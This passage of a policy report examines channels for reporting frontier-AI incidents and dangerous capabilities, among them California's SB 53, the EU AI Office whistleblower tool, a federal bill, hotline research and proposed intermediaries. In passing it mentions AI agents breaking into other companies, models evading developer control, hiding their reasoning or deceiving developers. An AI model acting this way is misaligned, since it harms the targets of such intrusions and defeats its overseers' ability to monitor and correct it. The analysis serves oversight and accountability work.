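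| What they can report | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; violations of law | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Violations of law; "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security |
| Who receives outside reports | Attorney General or a federal authority | AI Office | Federal government, including Congress |
| Protection from retaliation | Employee can sue | EU Whistleblower Directive, since August 2, 2026 | Employee could seek remedies, and could not be forced into private arbitration by an earlier agreement |

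### California's internal channel

The California Legislature's *CA SB53* requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give safety staff a way to report catastrophic risks and violations of the law anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share each new report and its response with its officers and directors, though not with anyone the report accuses. Directors can therefore no longer claim they were not told, although a report could take almost three months to reach them.

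Employees can go straight to the Attorney General or a federal authority without using this channel first, and the company may not punish them or use a contract to stop them. In court, a fired employee must show that the report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway.

That rule matters because companies can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower protection. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Her concerns included children's safety, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would probably not cover.

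*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the AI law research group LawAI, lists the high threshold among several weaknesses in the law. An employee who warns of 49 deaths may have no protection unless the company is also breaking the law. It is unclear who counts as safety staff, and a court may have to decide. The labor commissioner can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, so an employee's own lawsuit is the greater deterrent.

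The anonymity is also weaker than it looks, because no rule explicitly forbids a company from working out who sent a report, and guessing may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel. Employees need only good faith to use it, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Someone who properly reports an honest suspicion could therefore be identified and have no retaliation claim under SB 53.

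SB 53 does not cover contractors, whom companies often hire to test whether models are dangerous. Amendments removed them from the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law also does not protect staff of outside evaluators from retaliation, and evaluators are not on its list of people to whom safety staff may report. Even if Korbak's account is correct, the new provisions would probably not have protected what he told METR.

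OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets, The Information reported. Anthropic nevertheless supported SB 53, according to the Assembly committee. The argument about trade secrets is less persuasive when employees report to officials than when they publish. SB 53 exempts reports to officials from public-records requests and does not explicitly protect employees who go public.

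A protected report is useful only if the office that receives it can assess it and act on it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that officials must be able to understand and check a claim that a model has evaded its developer's control. The Attorney General's office has said it is hiring an AI expert. But LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. An engineer could therefore legally report a dangerous capability to an office that could not make the company fix it.

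### The European AI Office's inbox

In Europe, the office that receives the reports is also the regulator. An employee can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Anonymous tips often leave out details that investigators need, but officials can ask for them through a secure inbox without learning the person's name.

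The AI Office should report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases. At first, confidentiality was the main protection, because the EU's whistleblower directive did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until August 2, 2026, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. An employee's report may not lead to an investigation or a fine, since the Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

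Transformer suggests that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if they find no expert office at home. An engineer in San Francisco would benefit from the Office's discretion and expertise. But if the company identified and fired the engineer, a European directive would probably help little in a dispute under California employment law.

The Office has a separate complaints tool for people without inside knowledge. That tool requires a name and contact details, so a laboratory employee who used it by mistake would immediately lose anonymity.

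### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, who led the Senate's inquiry into Vioxx, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Its main advance over SB 53 is a lower threshold for protection. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed the irregular activity in May 2026 and feared that the agents would break into another company. Under the bill, the engineer would need a reasonable belief that this was a substantial and specific danger to the public, whereas SB 53 would require reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe or to believe that OpenAI was breaking the law.

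The bill would also weaken the agreements that the 2024 signers complained about. Senator Chris Coons' office says in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage current and former employees from going to the federal government.

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had produced another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). There is no public sign that Congress has enacted the whistleblower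 protections.

### Independent advice

An employee choosing among these channels may need a lawyer before saying anything. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), founded in Berlin, researches whistleblowing and supports individuals. Its *Contact Hub* directs insiders to specialized organizations, because many believe they can turn only to a journalist or an ordinary lawyer. Some of these organizations offer free legal advice and help with costs.

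These services mainly help an employee decide whether and how to report, so they are not intermediaries in the full sense. They could still improve what a regulator receives, because a lawyer can explain which office can act on a finding and which documents the employee may safely hand over. However, the employee's interests come first, and good advice may sometimes be to stay silent.

### How many reports there have been

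Neither the California Attorney General nor the EU AI Office has published a count of the reports it has received from AI employees. California's first count should appear in the anonymized annual summary that SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish beginning on January 1, 2027. The summary will cover only reports from safety staff that the office has reviewed, so it will miss concerns that companies resolved internally. A low number could mean that companies are safe, that employees are afraid to report, or that few of them know the law covers them.

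The nearest available figure is from AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, which tracked 30 selected cases in which AI insiders disclosed something anonymously between March 2025 and February 2026. Sixteen of the cases concerned safety. The insiders in those 16 went through journalists, so the figure does not show how many people approached a regulator. Someone who quietly used an official channel would probably not appear among the cases AIWI selected.

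### Do internal hotlines work?

The largest study of internal reporting, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), predates the AI laws. Stubben and Welch analyzed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies, using data from a firm that runs hotlines for other companies. The reports concerned matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation. Stubben and Welch examined how a company's use of its hotline related to its legal and financial record.

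Companies with busier hotlines had fewer material lawsuits and paid less to settle them, according to the FCPA Compliance Report's *Advantages of a Whistleblower Hotline*. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines* adds that they had fewer and smaller government fines and were typically more profitable. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a 2018 summary of the research, Stubben and Welch concluded that many reports may mean that a company's managers are trying to find problems early, not necessarily that the company has many problems.

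Many executives assume that fewer hotline reports are better. An article about the study from NAVEX Global (2018), a hotline provider, says that compliance officers at many firms described leadership teams with a goal of zero reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

The study shows a correlation, and good management could explain much of it. Managers who listen to complaints probably also keep better accounts and treat employees better, so their companies might face fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. Stubben and Welch found that companies used their hotlines less if they had weaker governance and internal controls or were growing rapidly. AI developers resemble the rapidly growing companies, so they might install hotlines and get few of the benefits seen elsewhere. Safety reports may also be harder to act on than a report of a stolen laptop,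 because confirming that a model is hiding its reasoning may take weeks of research.

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a hotline from that of good management, because researchers decide who gets a hotline. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tested hotlines where misconduct was punished mildly and hesitantly, which the researchers considered usual in practice, and found that such hotlines may do harm. People in an experiment do not risk their careers, so the result may not fully apply to companies. Still, it is a reason to doubt that SB 53's internal channel will help at a developer that investigates complaints and then changes nothing.

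### Containing a complaint

A company might also use an internal channel to learn who is unhappy, settle the matter privately and keep it from the authorities. In Stubben and Welch's data, busier internal hotlines were associated with fewer outside reports to regulators. Companies may have fixed the problems or persuaded employees to keep quiet. The falls in lawsuits and fines fit the first explanation better, but successful concealment could also produce them. Concealment is more worrying for AI, because a dangerous capability that has not yet hurt anyone leaves no victim to sue.

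A common argument for outside channels is that managers listen sooner when an employee can go elsewhere. SB 53 lets employees choose an outside channel at any time. The monthly updates it requires for employees who report internally also help, because managers know that an engineer who receives two updates with no news has good reason to call the Attorney General. This argument seems plausible, but it depends on employees believing that they can go outside the company without losing their jobs, and there is no evidence yet on whether AI companies' staff believe this.

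AIWI reports that of the six named whistleblowers it followed, three founded organizations that work on AI accountability, one kept the same job, and another won in court but still cannot find work. An insider who weighs those outcomes may well prefer to talk anonymously to a reporter. The public then hears about the problem, but the regulator learns only what the newspaper prints and usually cannot question the source. If the insider reported through the AI Office's inbox instead, the office could ask follow-up questions.

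## Comparing the cases: when intermediaries raise candor and when they weaken accountability

An employee who confides in an ombudsman takes less risk than one who writes to the European AI Office, but officials will probably never learn what the employee said. Most of the nine cases involve a similar trade-off.

| Case | Who controls the channel | Protection for the reporter | Duty to pass on | Who can block publication | What the regulator ends up with |
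|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reports (Hugging Face breach) | No intermediary | California keeps reports secret but grants no immunity | Developer must report events that fit the legal definition | State officials | A notice in the EU; in California, the full count only after an investigation began |
| CERT/CC | A federally funded university center | Researcher may stay unnamed | None | No vendor can | The public advisory, and sometimes an early warning |
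| Cyber-threat centers | Member companies; Homeland Security runs one exchange | Immunity for sharing, and a use limit | None | Members, by restricting who sees a warning | Traces of attacks that it can rarely use against the sender |
| Drug safety | FDA; sponsors appoint trial committees | A report is not an admission | Manufacturers must report; committees only advise sponsors | FDA, as with its hidden device files | Named products and full use of the reports |
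| NASA's aviation system | NASA | Removal of names, a use limit and waived penalties | Accidents and crimes only | NASA | Warnings without names |
| INPO | Nuclear utilities | The regulator's own promise not to act on evaluations | Utilities must report significant events themselves | INPO and its members | Evaluations to read, and the facts from utilities |
| Safety institutes | Governments | Confidentiality under voluntary agreements | None publicly known | The institute; in the US, perhaps the White House | Nothing guaranteed |
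| Embedded evaluators | Outside groups, with the developer's consent | Developer can redact secrets | None known | The developer, in part | Mostly what the public sees |
| Whistleblower channels | The company or a public office | Anonymity and some protection from retaliation | None for internal channels; outside ones go straight to officials | Whoever receives the report | A detailed tip, which it may lack the power to act on |

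Few of these cases combine strong protection for those who report with a well-informed regulator. Pilots get the most protection, but the FAA receives their warnings without names. The FDA can use everything drug makers send it, and they get almost no protection. Nuclear power comes closest to having both, because utilities must also report the facts directly to the regulator.

### Seven choices and three kinds of report

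Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They describe a reporting system by seven choices:

- its goal, which is either to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible for them;
- who reports, and to whom;
- whether it covers safety, security or violations of people's rights;
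- how close to harm an event must come, from a hidden hazard to an actual injury;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- who knows the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing, publishing, auditing or punishing.

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability limits its other design choices. People admit mistakes more readily when they won't be punished for them, but punishment requires names and evidence. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both goals, and suggest building a separate system for each. In the nine industries they studied, regulators usually ran the mandatory systems, and agencies without enforcement powers usually ran the ones meant for learning. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that would reflect badly on its own work.

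*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes combining several reporting systems. Companies would have to report certain incidents, anyone in the industry could report others voluntarily, and the public could report harm directly. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents.

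Hospitals provide evidence against relying on voluntary reporting. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over roughly the same period. The voluntary system covered only deaths and severe harm, so the two figures may not count the same events, but that difference is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold gap.

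Reports from the public matter because companies' own monitoring misses some incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents.

### A simple model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer reports a finding if

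cost of reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for silence.

Suppose reporting a finding would do the developer 10 units of harm through legal risk, bad press and lost secrets. If the developer stays silent, there is a 20 percent chance that someone discovers the finding, and the penalty is then 30 units. The expected harm from silence is 0.2 × 30 = 6 units, so the developer stays silent. If an intermediary's protections reduce the harm from reporting from 10 units to 5, the developer reports.

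A government could get the same result without any protection by making discovery more likely. If the chance of discovery were 40 percent, the expected loss from silence would be 12, more than the 10 from reporting. Better tracing of agents, whistleblower protection and inspections all raise the chance of discovery.

The number of findings the regulator can act on depends on what share developers report, what share of those reaches the regulator, and what share of those it can use.

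- Direct reporting: developers report 30 percent, and the regulator can use all of it, which gives 0.30.
- Through an intermediary: developers report 80 percent, the intermediary passes on half, and the regulator can use 60 percent of what it gets. That gives 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.24.

Out of 100 findings, the intermediary learns of 80, but the regulator can act on only 24, six fewer than before. The regulator can act on more findings than before only if the share passed on times the usable share exceeds 0.375 (0.30 ÷ 0.80), and in this example the product is 0.30. Passing on 65 percent instead of 50 would be enough, since 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39.

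This comparison assumes that the intermediary replaces direct reporting. If developers still sent the original 30 findings directly to the regulator, and the intermediary collected only the other 50, the regulator could act on 30 + (50 × 0.50 × 0.60) = 45 findings. An intermediary therefore does the least damage to accountability when companies cannot use it to avoid a direct duty. The count also leaves out repairs that other developers may make because of a warning the regulator could never have used.

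### Where the model fits and where it fails

Aviation fits this pattern well because radar makes discovery likely and a waiver makes reporting less risky. CERT/CC also fits, because an outsider already knows about the flaw. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured only what physicians said they would do, but the result agrees with how Danish pilots and controllers behaved.

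The model fits railroads badly because it has no term for what a company gets back for reporting. NASA runs a confidential system for reporting close calls on American railroads, based on its aviation system. Only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. The model fits the federal exchange for cyber threats badly for the same reason. That exchange lost most of its participants without any change in the law. Wei and Heim suspect that AI would resemble rail more than aviation, because developers compete fiercely and share little about their AI models.

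Anthropic had no settled duty to tell the government about its visa applications. A benefit from reporting could also explain why it did, since a reputation for openness may help a company that markets itself on safety.

The model assumes that a developer knows what happened, but Anthropic's first search missed one of its four break-ins, and doctors often fail to recognize a drug reaction. Fear of liability can also lead companies to avoid finding out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the results of their investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence. A company that keeps fewer records is less likely to be found out, so a heavier penalty for silence could lead it to investigate less instead of reporting more.

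Intel kept Spectre and Meltdown from the US government mainly because it thought secrecy protected users, so less fear of punishment would have changed little. With rofecoxib, by contrast, the FDA had the data but could not order a new label, and regulators can use a finding only if they have the power to act on it.

### Warnings that help a rival

Competition can also discourage reporting. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses game theory to study a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the public. The warning lets defenders prepare, but a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead stay silent more often because they have more to lose.

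Ding's worked example also uses invented values. The percentages in its first two rows refer to laboratories that have found a danger.

| | Public warnings, moderate reward | Public warnings, high reward | Moderate reward, plus a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Public warnings that make the rival speed up | 61% | 100% | 8% |
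| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

Higher rewards and confidential channels both bring in more reports, but higher rewards also make an accident more likely. A confidential channel makes one less likely because it lets advanced laboratories warn defenders without alerting the rival. This is a strong argument for intermediaries, and it does not depend on fear of punishment.

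But this argument applies only to an intermediary that keeps findings from competitors. A developer that reports a dangerous capability to the Frontier Model Forum's exchange may be telling the companies most likely to speed up about it. The argument also concerns only candor, since Ding's model includes defenders but no regulator.

### Why more reports can mean several things

A rise in reports may reflect wider use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that raw counts don't show whether a system is more harmful or just more widely deployed. If agents cause 100 incidents in a million tasks one year and 150 in three million the next, the total rises by half while the rate per task falls by half.

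Reporting rules also affect how many incidents regulators learn about. According to Dixon and Frase, the US road safety agency investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After it ordered companies to report such crashes, it recorded 522 in less than two years. These figures do not show that the cars became more dangerous, because the order made many more crashes visible and the threshold for reporting a crash is much lower than for investigating one.

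More reports also don't prove that companies are being more candid. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) points out that vague definitions can lead companies to report too much if they fear punishment for leaving something out, or too little if they doubt the legal protections apply. The same developer can submit many trivial reports and still fail to report a serious finding.

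Comparing reports with other sources is a better test of candor. The longer version of Wei and Heim's paper describes a study which estimated that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and airliners reached the FAA's reporting systems. At least ten other sources supplemented the main one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends supporting independent databases for the same purpose. These would help check reports of escapes and break-ins, which leave victims, but not reports of test results that stay inside the laboratory. For those, Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential test records that developers would have to give an oversight body.

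### One test result, four channels

Suppose a developer's staff discover on a Monday that an unreleased model gives people without scientific training serious help in making a pathogen. For the next three months, the company keeps the model for internal use only. For the table, suppose also that the company is willing to use each voluntary channel.

| Channel | Who knows after a week | Who knows after three months |
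|---|---|---|
| Existing incident laws | The developer | Possibly California's emergency office |
| Frontier Model Forum | Up to five other large developers | The same companies, and no government as far as outsiders know |
| US safety institute | Its testers, and perhaps the National Security Agency | Officials who can advise, and perhaps the White House |
| Proposed federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse and the agencies it alerts | Agencies preparing defenses; a regulator only if it is one of them |

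The result is probably not a reportable incident under any of the laws that Sidhu and colleagues compare, since it involves neither harm nor a model that deceived its developer. SB 53 separately requires large developers to send California periodic summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. Those summaries might mention the result but need not describe how an outsider could misuse the model.

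In the clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues propose, a coordinator inside the US government would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities and pass important reports to "defender" agencies. Health and security officials could then test the model themselves and start on countermeasures before a rival released a similar model. Apollo Research would start the process sooner by having developers share early signs of a dangerous capability as soon as they see them.

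Sending the result could itself be illegal. Hersman notes that export-control law restricts sharing information that could help spread weapons, so a laboratory may consider it safer to stay silent. Hersman also notes that no established channel exists for biological findings. In *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee want Congress to make the Bureau of Industry and Security the clearinghouse. The bureau enforces export controls, so it could tell companies what they may legally send, but it could also penalize them. Hersman proposes a new center whose data could not be used to punish them. Developers would probably tell such a center more, but a regulator would need its own source to hold them accountable.

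According to Hersman, the US government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos and Fable 5 models on June 12, 2026, over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on June 30. Federal officials could evidently act on a serious concern, but the response was improvised, and she thinks it damaged trust. A company deciding whether to report the pathogen result would have to consider that it might lose its main products for weeks.

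### A direct duty beside a protected channel

People with different politics have made similar proposals about the scope of reporting. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society told Bloomberg Government that companies should have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and could report near misses voluntarily. Adam Thierer, who warned in the same article that reporting invites lawsuits, also favored focusing on critical incidents and specific capabilities. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al., 2025) compares 11 reporting systems and recommends starting with a narrow mandate, because a broad one can overwhelm officials with poor reports.

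The mandate should still cover the pathogen result. If developers had to report a capability only after someone used it, officials would have no time to prepare. Kolt and colleagues worry that developers will test less if they must hand over bad results. That concern is serious, so the law would need to require the tests as well as the reports.

Companies will look for ways around the wording of reporting rules. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that denied defects when regulators asked about them. One later recalled its cars for the same defects. Some states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach reporting, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. After states closed the loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13 percent. An AI rule that named tests and scores would be harder to evade than one like California's, which depends on whether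 an event "materially" increased catastrophic risk.

The first notice can be short. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests asking for more documentation as severity rises, so minor reports would take little work.

Near misses should go to a body without power to punish. One hospital study that Wei and Heim cite found that 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, so most of the lessons may come from near misses. GovAI would make these reports mandatory too, and the contrast between Denmark's compulsory system and the railroads' voluntary one supports that approach. There are only a few large developers, so if two or three did not take part, a voluntary exchange would have little to compare.

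A company might label a grave event a near miss to get the protection. NASA's rule for accidents and crimes suggests requiring the intermediary to pass on any mislabeled event with the company's name attached.

### Protecting the report but not the facts

Without a limit on how regulators can use a report, companies will let their lawyers decide what to write down. But if the limit covers every fact in the report, a company whose agent attacked someone could shield its own logs from the regulator by describing the attack in full. The aviation rule avoids both problems by protecting a pilot's report but not the radar record. A similar rule for AI could bar the regulator from citing the developer's report but still let it demand the logs, question staff and hear from the victim.

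The developer controls the logs, unlike radar data, and the regulator may not know what to ask for until it reads the report. Lawmakers must therefore decide whether the regulator can use a report as a lead. If so, the regulator could read about an event and then demand the logs, so the report would have little protection. Otherwise, the regulator must show that it learned of the event elsewhere, which may be impossible for something that happened inside a laboratory.

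Whether a regulator may use reports as leads should depend on the severity of the event. For near misses, the law should bar this use, because the regulator would mostly be giving up cases it would never have heard about otherwise. For grave events, the law should allow it, since companies have to report them anyway and the public has more to lose if nobody investigates. Companies would have to preserve their logs in both cases, because the underlying facts could otherwise disappear.

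Reducing penalties can encourage companies to report violations without requiring secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbors for companies that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. A safe harbor would change what developers do only if it bound the states as well as federal agencies.

### Auditing the intermediary

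An intermediary that keeps secrets can fail for years without anyone noticing, as happened with the FDA's hidden device reports.

An auditor with access to an intermediary's files could measure how often it forwards the reports it should. Suppose the auditor draws 200 reports at random and judges that 40 met the rule for telling the regulator. If the intermediary forwarded 30 of those 40, its forwarding rate was 75 percent. The auditor could then ask the regulator how many of the 30 it had been able to use, and publish both percentages without revealing any finding.

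The auditor should answer to the legislature or an inspector general, not to the developers that supply the reports. Developers may object that a few vetted auditors would add some risk of leaks, but the added risk is small because the intermediary's staff already read everything, and CERT/CC's record suggests that such leaks are rare.

The intermediary's files cannot show what developers left out. Auditors would also have to visit developers, sample their test results and logs, and check how many reportable findings reached the intermediary. INPO visits nuclear plants without legal power, but AI developers would probably need a legal obligation to let auditors in.
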